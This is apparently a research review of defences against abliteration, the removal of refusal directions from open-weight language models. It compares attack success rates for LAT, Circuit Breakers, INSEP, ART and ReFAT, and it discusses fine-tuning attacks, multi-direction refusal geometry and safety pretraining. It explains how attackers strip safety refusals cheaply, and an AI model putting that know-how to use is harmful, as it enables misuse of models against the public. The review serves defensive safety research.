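The results for LAT vary just as much, even on a single model. For LAT on Llama-3-8B, four papers report an ASR under ablation:

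| Tested by | Undefended (%) | LAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The DeepRefusal paper | 92.5 | 91.0 |
| Coalson and Hong | 92.0 | 51.5 |
| The ReFAT paper | 53.3 | 45.0 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 85.1 | 6.8 |

Different prompts and judges can't easily explain a range from no protection to almost complete protection. Differences in over-refusal may help explain it. The LAT model in the last row answered only 20.8% of harmless XSTest requests, while the one that Coalson and Hong tested answered 60%. A model that refuses most harmless requests will probably also refuse more after ablation. Muhamed and colleagues cite an earlier paper on LAT than the others do, so they may also have tested a different version of the method.

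Some results are consistent across papers. For Circuit Breakers on Llama-3-8B, the DeepRefusal paper reports an ASR of 1.2% when the attacker estimates a new direction, and Muhamed and colleagues report 1.1%. The defence also works on some other models, but not all. Muhamed and colleagues found that it lowered ASR from 84.9% to 0.0% on Yi-1.5-9B and from 87.0% to 6.5% on GLM-4-9B, but only from 90.7% to 77.6% on Qwen3-8B and from 66.5% to 65.0% on Gemma-2-9B. In the INSEP benchmark, Circuit Breakers barely changed harm under plain ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.801 to 0.797. Most developers in this field first tested their defences on Llama models, which is a reason to doubt results that cover only that family.

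### How much better settings help

A retest with default settings can be unfair to a method that needs adjusting for each model. Brugere and colleagues therefore ran an automatic search on Qwen2.5-7B, with 100 trials for each of five defences. They left out LAT and Booster because of problems in training. The table gives the highest composite among each method's three leading trials, and the attack that did most damage to that model:

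| Defence | Composite, default | Composite, tuned | Worst attack on the tuned model | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.949 | SOM | 0.055 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.459 | 0.763 | Plain ablation | 0.824 |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.743 | Heretic | 0.025 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 | SOM | 0.446 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.398 | Heretic | 0.713 |

Tuning improved AMRA and Circuit Breakers by about 0.3, so their results with default settings badly understate how well they can perform. INSEP gained the least, and two of its three leading trials did worse than its default settings.

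The paper names Circuit Breakers as the best tuned rival, which is true on average, but the tuned model failed completely against plain ablation, the simplest attack on the weights. To save time, the tuning search measured harm only under ACE and prefilling, and it found settings that defend against those two attacks but not against plain ablation. If the composite used the model's worst attack instead of the average, it would be about 0.16.

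AMRA is the more serious competitor. Its worst-case composite would be about 0.73, not far below the 0.776 that INSEP reached with default settings. But it made the model less useful, as about one reply in six was evasive and the MMLU score was 70.8 instead of 78.6. Each tuned figure also comes from a single training run, the best of many, and AMRA varies a lot between runs. With default settings on this model, its composite of 0.416 had a standard error of 0.197 over three seeds. A developer who trained it again with the same settings might get a much worse result.

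### Whose test is it?

Brugere and colleagues built INSEP, the winning method, and several features of the benchmark favour it. Their attackers estimate the refusal direction from mostly the same prompts that INSEP trained on. The researchers also chose INSEP's training data by comparing eight versions on Llama-3.2-1B under their own attacks. This choice probably gave INSEP only a small advantage, because the versions' composite scores ranged only from 0.656 to 0.700. Unlike most of its rivals, INSEP also trains explicitly against prefilling. That can't explain its lead, because without the prefilling results its average composite score is 0.789 and the next best, ART's, is 0.540.

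The benchmark tests ART alone, although Kuo and colleagues proposed it as an addition to another safeguard. This may not have lowered ART's results much, because in the original experiments on Gemma, pairing ART with another safeguard improved on ART alone only against the combined attack, which the benchmark doesn't include. The benchmark also leaves fine-tuning attacks out of its main comparison and doesn't test an attacker who optimizes a new direction against the defended model.

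The missing defences are a larger gap. DDO appeared in September 2026, after the experiments were finished. DeepRefusal and extended-refusal tuning are in the paper's survey but not in its tests, and Fail-Closed Alignment is in neither. DeepRefusal is the most regrettable omission, because it trains against both ablation and prefilling and its original models or code are available, as the comparison by Coalson and Hong shows. RepBend, which reshapes a model's internal representations during training, would also have been a strong defence to compare. In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, Heretic's ASR against RepBend on Llama-3-8B was only 1.3%, and the model still answered 98.4% of harmless XSTest requests. On Mistral-7B, however, RepBend hardly reduced ASR under plain ablation.

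No other team appears to have repeated the INSEP benchmark or tested INSEP itself. Brugere and colleagues withheld their defended models for safety reasons, so anyone checking the results has to retrain them. The INSEP benchmark also seems to be the only outside test of ART. *Fool's Gold* cites success rates of 49% to 68% for attacks on ART, but takes these figures from ART's own paper. Muhamed and colleagues didn't include ART in their comparison, although one of them, Virginia Smith, also co-wrote the ART paper.

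So far, teams have usually found their own method to be the best or close to it. Truong compared AMRA with other defences and reports that it generally scored best after abliteration. In the INSEP benchmark, AMRA has the lowest average composite score of all. Both results can be correct, because Truong measured refusal but not whether the replies were coherent or direct. A comparison by a team that built none of these methods, using the developers' own models where those exist, could settle more of these disagreements than another comparison by the inventors of a new defence.

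## What can training against one direction not cover?

A model could resist every abliteration attack in the INSEP benchmark and still be easy to misuse. Its refusals may depend on directions that training never removed. Fine-tuning also gets around these defences, and in a test of seven, it worked about as well with a defence as without one. The harmful knowledge stays in the model, so anyone who gets past the refusals can use it.

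### How many directions does refusal have?

Arditi and colleagues call their refusal direction necessary and sufficient for refusal because removing it stops refusals and adding it causes them. Other directions could pass the same two tests. For example, if one direction represents that a request is dangerous and activates a second direction that triggers the refusal, removing either would stop the refusal, and adding either might cause one.

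In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues looked for such directions by extending RDO, the gradient search that Fail-Closed Alignment later used. They were after concept cones, regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. A cone contains every combination

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + ... + λₖvₖ, with no λ below 0

where v₁ to vₖ are directions at right angles to each other. With v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), the direction (0.6, 0.8) is in the cone and (-0.6, 0.8) is not. The definition leaves out negative multiples because they would weaken refusal instead of strengthening it. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone and tested whether the models still refused without each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions across all their models, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

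In this test, removing a single direction from a five-dimensional cone is enough to stop refusals, so the cone does not give the model five independent ways to refuse. It gives an attacker more directions to choose from without making the model more robust. A defence trained against one direction in a cone may not cover the others, which could be why a direction found with RDO did more damage to DeepRefusal on Llama3-8B than a difference-in-means direction did.

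*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), by Piras, Mura and colleagues, introduced the self-organizing map attack that the INSEP benchmark includes. Piras and colleagues conclude that refusal is better understood as a manifold, a region that can curve, than as a single direction. They find variety in the activations on harmful prompts but use a single average for the harmless prompts, partly because the activations on those are all very similar.

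The benchmark supports this view only in part. On the undefended models, the SOM attack had an average harm score of 0.418, slightly below the 0.455 for plain ablation, so removing several directions worked no better than removing one. Against INSEP, SOM was the strongest attack on four of the eight models, but its average harm score was only 0.113. Brugere and colleagues attribute SOM's relative strength there to its removal of local directions that INSEP's loss does not cover. The additional directions may matter more once a model is defended against removal of the main one.

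### Recognizing harm without refusing

The difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts can mix a signal that the request is harmful with a signal that the model is about to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that models represent the two signals separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations on the tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction clustered by whether the model refused.

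The two groupings did not always match closely. Zhao and colleagues found stronger evidence than the clusters that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, because they also changed the activations instead of only observing them. In a task designed so that the two signals should have different effects, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction pushed the model's replies opposite ways. Outside that task, adding the harmfulness direction could also make a model refuse, which on its own might suggest a single signal.

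This separation partly helps defenders. If a model can still recognize harm after losing its refusal direction, training can use that recognition to rebuild the refusal, which would help explain how ReFAT and DeepRefusal can work. But the separation also gives attackers a second signal to interfere with, and attackers who read other token positions may pick up a different mixture of the harm and refusal signals.

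### Different directions, similar effects

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, the model's lack of an ability, or an unclear request. The directions were distinct, but those for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to the rest.

When Joad and colleagues steered models by adding these directions, each direction gave about the same trade-off between refusing more of the harmful requests and refusing more of the harmless ones. They explain this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features. Most kinds of refusal appear to share a core of features, and features specific to each kind affect the refusal's style.

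Brugere and colleagues reasonably interpret the steering results to mean that the directions change how a model refuses more than whether it refuses. But Joad and colleagues also report that ablation leaves several refusal components in place. Both results can hold, because adding a direction only has to activate the shared core, while removing one leaves any other signals that reach it. The ablation result is more relevant to defences against abliteration.

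Young cites two other studies in which a single direction largely controls refusal. This is why training against that direction helps, but neither study shows that it is the only one an attacker could use. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one dimension was enough to steer refusals on safety grounds. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that one dominant direction governed refusal in Llama-3-8B, and that smaller ones, such as a direction for role-play, adjusted it.

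Training can also change the number and position of the directions. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), whom Young also cites, found that adversarial safety training of one 7-billion-parameter model moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more dimensions. The same shift is a risk with ReFAT and DeepRefusal, and DeepRefusal's result on Llama-2 7B resembles it. More encouragingly, Young cites an experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in which more varied refusal openings spread refusal over more dimensions and made removing a single direction less effective. This gives some independent support to the idea behind extended-refusal tuning.

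INSEP recalculates its direction at every step, and Brugere and colleagues think this partly deals with the problem. They suggest that reducing separability along several axes at once would work better, but have not tried it. The most direct response so far is Fail-Closed Alignment, which trains against a growing set of directions.

### What 100 steps of fine-tuning do

The evidence on fine-tuning is simpler. Brugere and colleagues ran their 100-step fine-tuning attack against all seven defences on Llama-3.2-1B, with three seeds per defence. The table gives harm scores for this attack and for the abliteration attack that did most damage. The last column is the higher of the two, which is what an attacker who can choose between them would get:

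| Defence | Fine-tuning | Strongest abliteration attack | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.705 | 0.286 | 0.705 |
| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 | 0.716 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 | 0.717 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 | 0.759 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 | 0.769 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004 | 0.790 |

After fine-tuning, every defended model scores within 0.07 of the undefended one, and four of the seven score worse. INSEP lowers the harm from abliteration by 0.686, but from an attacker who can use either method by only 0.115. ART looks nearly perfect against abliteration but makes even less difference to this attacker. LAT's score of 0.004 is not a real success either, because under abliteration the model also refused every harmless request.

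Booster's weak result is the most surprising, since it was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues also found that it helped very little on Llama-3.1 8B, with an ASR of 71.8% after fine-tuning, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary chat model. TAR did considerably better in their test, but the INSEP benchmark doesn't include it. ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning in either paper.

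Brugere and colleagues say they left fine-tuning out of their main benchmark because it doesn't separate the defences. That is a good reason to leave it out of a ranking, but for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, the lack of any difference may be the most important result in the paper. Brugere and colleagues also cite Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), who argue that tampering attacks of this kind give conservative estimates of the worst-case harm a model could do. By that reasoning, the last column is a better guide than the one before it.

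The experiment covers one small model and one fine-tuning setup. It reports only how harmful the fine-tuned models' replies were, not how coherent or direct. The defences might differ on a larger model or under a weaker attack. But of these methods, only Booster trains against fine-tuning, so there is no particular reason to expect better results in other settings.

### What is it worth to block the cheapest attack?

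An attacker who only wants a model that complies will use whichever method costs least:

cost to the attacker = min(cost of abliteration, cost of fine-tuning, cost of any other method)

Suppose abliteration takes 1 unit of effort and fine-tuning takes 4. If a defence raises the effort needed for abliteration to 50, the attacker can switch to fine-tuning and spend only 4. The defence's value therefore depends on how much harder the next easiest attack is than abliteration was before.

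The difference in cost between fine-tuning a model and removing its refusal direction may be very small, since either attack can cost less than $5. Fine-tuning requires more memory because it uses gradients, and the attacker needs some knowledge of how to train a model without ruining it. It also requires training examples, though these may not need to be harmful. Kuo and colleagues cite work by Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) in which language models unlearned refusal from only 1,000 harmless samples.

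Sharing further reduces the benefit of making refusal harder to remove, because one person can fine-tune the model and publish the result. Young notes that many abliterated models are already public. Blocking abliteration could still reduce the number of such models, because automatic tools would no longer work on every new release and fewer people would be able to produce a good version. For a popular model, though, one good version is enough to supply everyone who wants it.

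The training has other benefits even if it doesn't stop a determined attacker. ReFAT and Fail-Closed Alignment also made models more resistant to several kinds of jailbreak prompts. This helps companies that run open-weight models as a service, because their users can write prompts but can't change the weights. Protection against abliteration is also more useful when something else already makes fine-tuning harder, which is the best argument for layering ART on TAR even though TAR reduces general ability.

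### Would it help to remove the harmful knowledge?

None of the defences that Kuo and colleagues tested brought ASR under attack down to its unattacked level, and all of them left the model's harmful knowledge in place. The researchers conclude that truly robust safety for open-weight models will require defences that eliminate this knowledge instead of relying on refusal.

Abliteration teaches a model nothing, so its success is good evidence that the knowledge remains. Young also cites research in which preference optimization, a common method of safety tuning, taught a model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text but left that ability in place.

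Removing the knowledge from a model is only a proposal, since Kuo and colleagues didn't test it. There is some indirect evidence that it could work, because removing refusal makes a model willing to try, but its abilities still limit what it can do. Young cites an experiment in which removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study he cites, abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size.

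### Safety training from the start

Developers can also change what a model reads in the first place. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested models from a project called Safety Pretraining, which builds safety into the original training data. All of them are versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which makes it possible to compare different treatments of the data:

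- the raw mixture of text, without any safety treatment
- only text that safety classifiers rated safe
- safe text plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones
- the rewritten version with metatags, labels that mark harmful content
- the rewritten version with example conversations in which the model refuses
- all of these together

Agnihotri and colleagues gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after abliteration, and had ChatGPT-5 classify the replies as refusals or non-refusals. They compared its classifications with human labels for ten prompts across all the models, and the two correlated at about 0.98.

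The model with the full treatment kept nearly all of its refusals. Adding metatags to the rewritten text also helped a great deal, as did example refusals. The model trained on rewritten text alone refused the most harmful prompts before the attack but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The models trained on raw text and on safe text alone also became noticeably less likely to refuse. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signals for refusal more widely through the model.

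They also conclude that training on refusals alone is easy to undo, but none of the six versions was trained that way. The only version with example refusals and no metatags also has the rewritten text, and it held up better than the version with only the rewritten text.

The attack may also have been weak. According to the paper, Agnihotri and colleagues centred the activations within each class before looking for the main direction of variation. If they did exactly that, they removed the difference between the class means. In the earlier example, harmful activations average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). Subtracting each class's own average moves both averages to (0, 0), and the difference of (3, 4) disappears. The main direction of the remaining variation could reflect something else, such as the topic of the prompts. The attack also removed no refusals from a Qwen3 model, whereas Muhamed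 and colleagues reached an ASR of 90.7% on an undefended Qwen3-8B by ablation. The full treatment might therefore do much worse against a stronger attack.

The sample is also only 50 harmful prompts. At that size, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only large differences between versions are meaningful.

Above all, the experiment doesn't test the claim by Kuo and colleagues, because it counts refusals and doesn't measure knowledge. After abliteration, a model that never read about a dangerous procedure might agree to explain it and then write something useless. The study would count this as a failure, even though removing the knowledge should produce this result. Testing the claim would require checking whether the attacked models' answers were correct and useful, and comparing models trained with and without the relevant text.

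### What filtering the training data can't do

Even perfect filtering would not stop a model from helping with many harmful requests, because they need no special knowledge. A model that can write a polite email from a bank can also write a phishing email, and no filter could remove one ability and keep the other. Filtering suits subjects where the danger comes from specific technical information that few ordinary users need. It is much less useful for harassment, fraud or propaganda, which draw on general skill with language.

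An attacker can also put the missing information back by pasting a document into the prompt and asking the model to explain it, or by fine-tuning the model on the relevant text. Fine-tuning requires finding that text and teaching the model something new, which should take more work than restoring an ability it already has. TAR and SEAM assume an attacker who fine-tunes the model, so filtering and resistance to fine-tuning could work well together, although none of the experiments here combines them.

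A developer also has to filter the data before pretraining, the stage that takes the most computing time, so filtering can't help with a model that already exists. ReFAT, ART and INSEP all start from a finished chat model and take comparatively little computing time. Their protection is narrower, but far more developers can use them.

For these reasons, removing knowledge is better used alongside durable refusal than in place of it. A filtered model can still answer many harmful requests with general skills, so it has to refuse them, and abliteration would remove those refusals.

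### Are newer open-weight models harder to abliterate?

The developer of Heretic claims that attacks using a refusal direction increasingly fail on the latest models. Young's comparison of five older and newer releases, dated November 2026, found no such general trend. The table gives the change in refusal rate from the older release to the newer one, in percentage points. A positive number means that the newer model refused more harmful prompts. The third column averages several attacks that remove refusal directions, and the last is for an attack that changes the weights without estimating a direction:

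| Pair | Before any attack | After removing directions | After the other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | -26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | -2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | -1.2 | -0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Olmo-3.1-32B shows the clearest improvement. It refused about as often as its predecessor before any attack, but far more often after attacks on refusal directions. Measured with a second judge model, the gain was 32.3 points, close to the 36.9 in the table. But the advantage disappeared under the attack that doesn't use a direction.

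The other results are less certain. The newer Qwen models already refused more before the attack, which accounts for most or all of their advantage after direction removal. Gemma's small gain came entirely from malicious-code prompts that Young compiled himself. The newer model gained 49.3 points on those prompts but lost 6.8 on the four public collections. When Young repeated the search on the two smallest models, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. He ran it only once on each of the larger models, and the OLMo increase was the only raw difference that stood out from this variation under both ways he modelled it.

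Young didn't investigate whether any of the developers had trained for this resistance. The newer models differ from the older ones in size, architecture, training data and safety tuning, and any of these could make a particular edit less effective. More varied refusals might explain OLMo's resistance, given the experiment on the smaller OLMo 2 model, but Young didn't measure how widely refusals are spread in Olmo-3.1-32B. A developer's account of its safety training, along with a version of the model trained without the relevant step, would be much better evidence than a comparison of two releases.

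INSEP, AMRA and DDO all try to spoil the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, which doesn't help against an attack that doesn't use one. Young recommends also testing defences built around the direction against this kind of attack.

An attacker could also get lower refusal rates than he did, because each of his searches had a fixed budget. His most successful attacks left Qwen3.8-27B refusing 14.0% of the harmful prompts and Olmo-3.1-32B refusing 10.8%. Other people had already published versions of the same two models that refused 1.4% and 0.7%, with average scores on general tests within one point of the originals.
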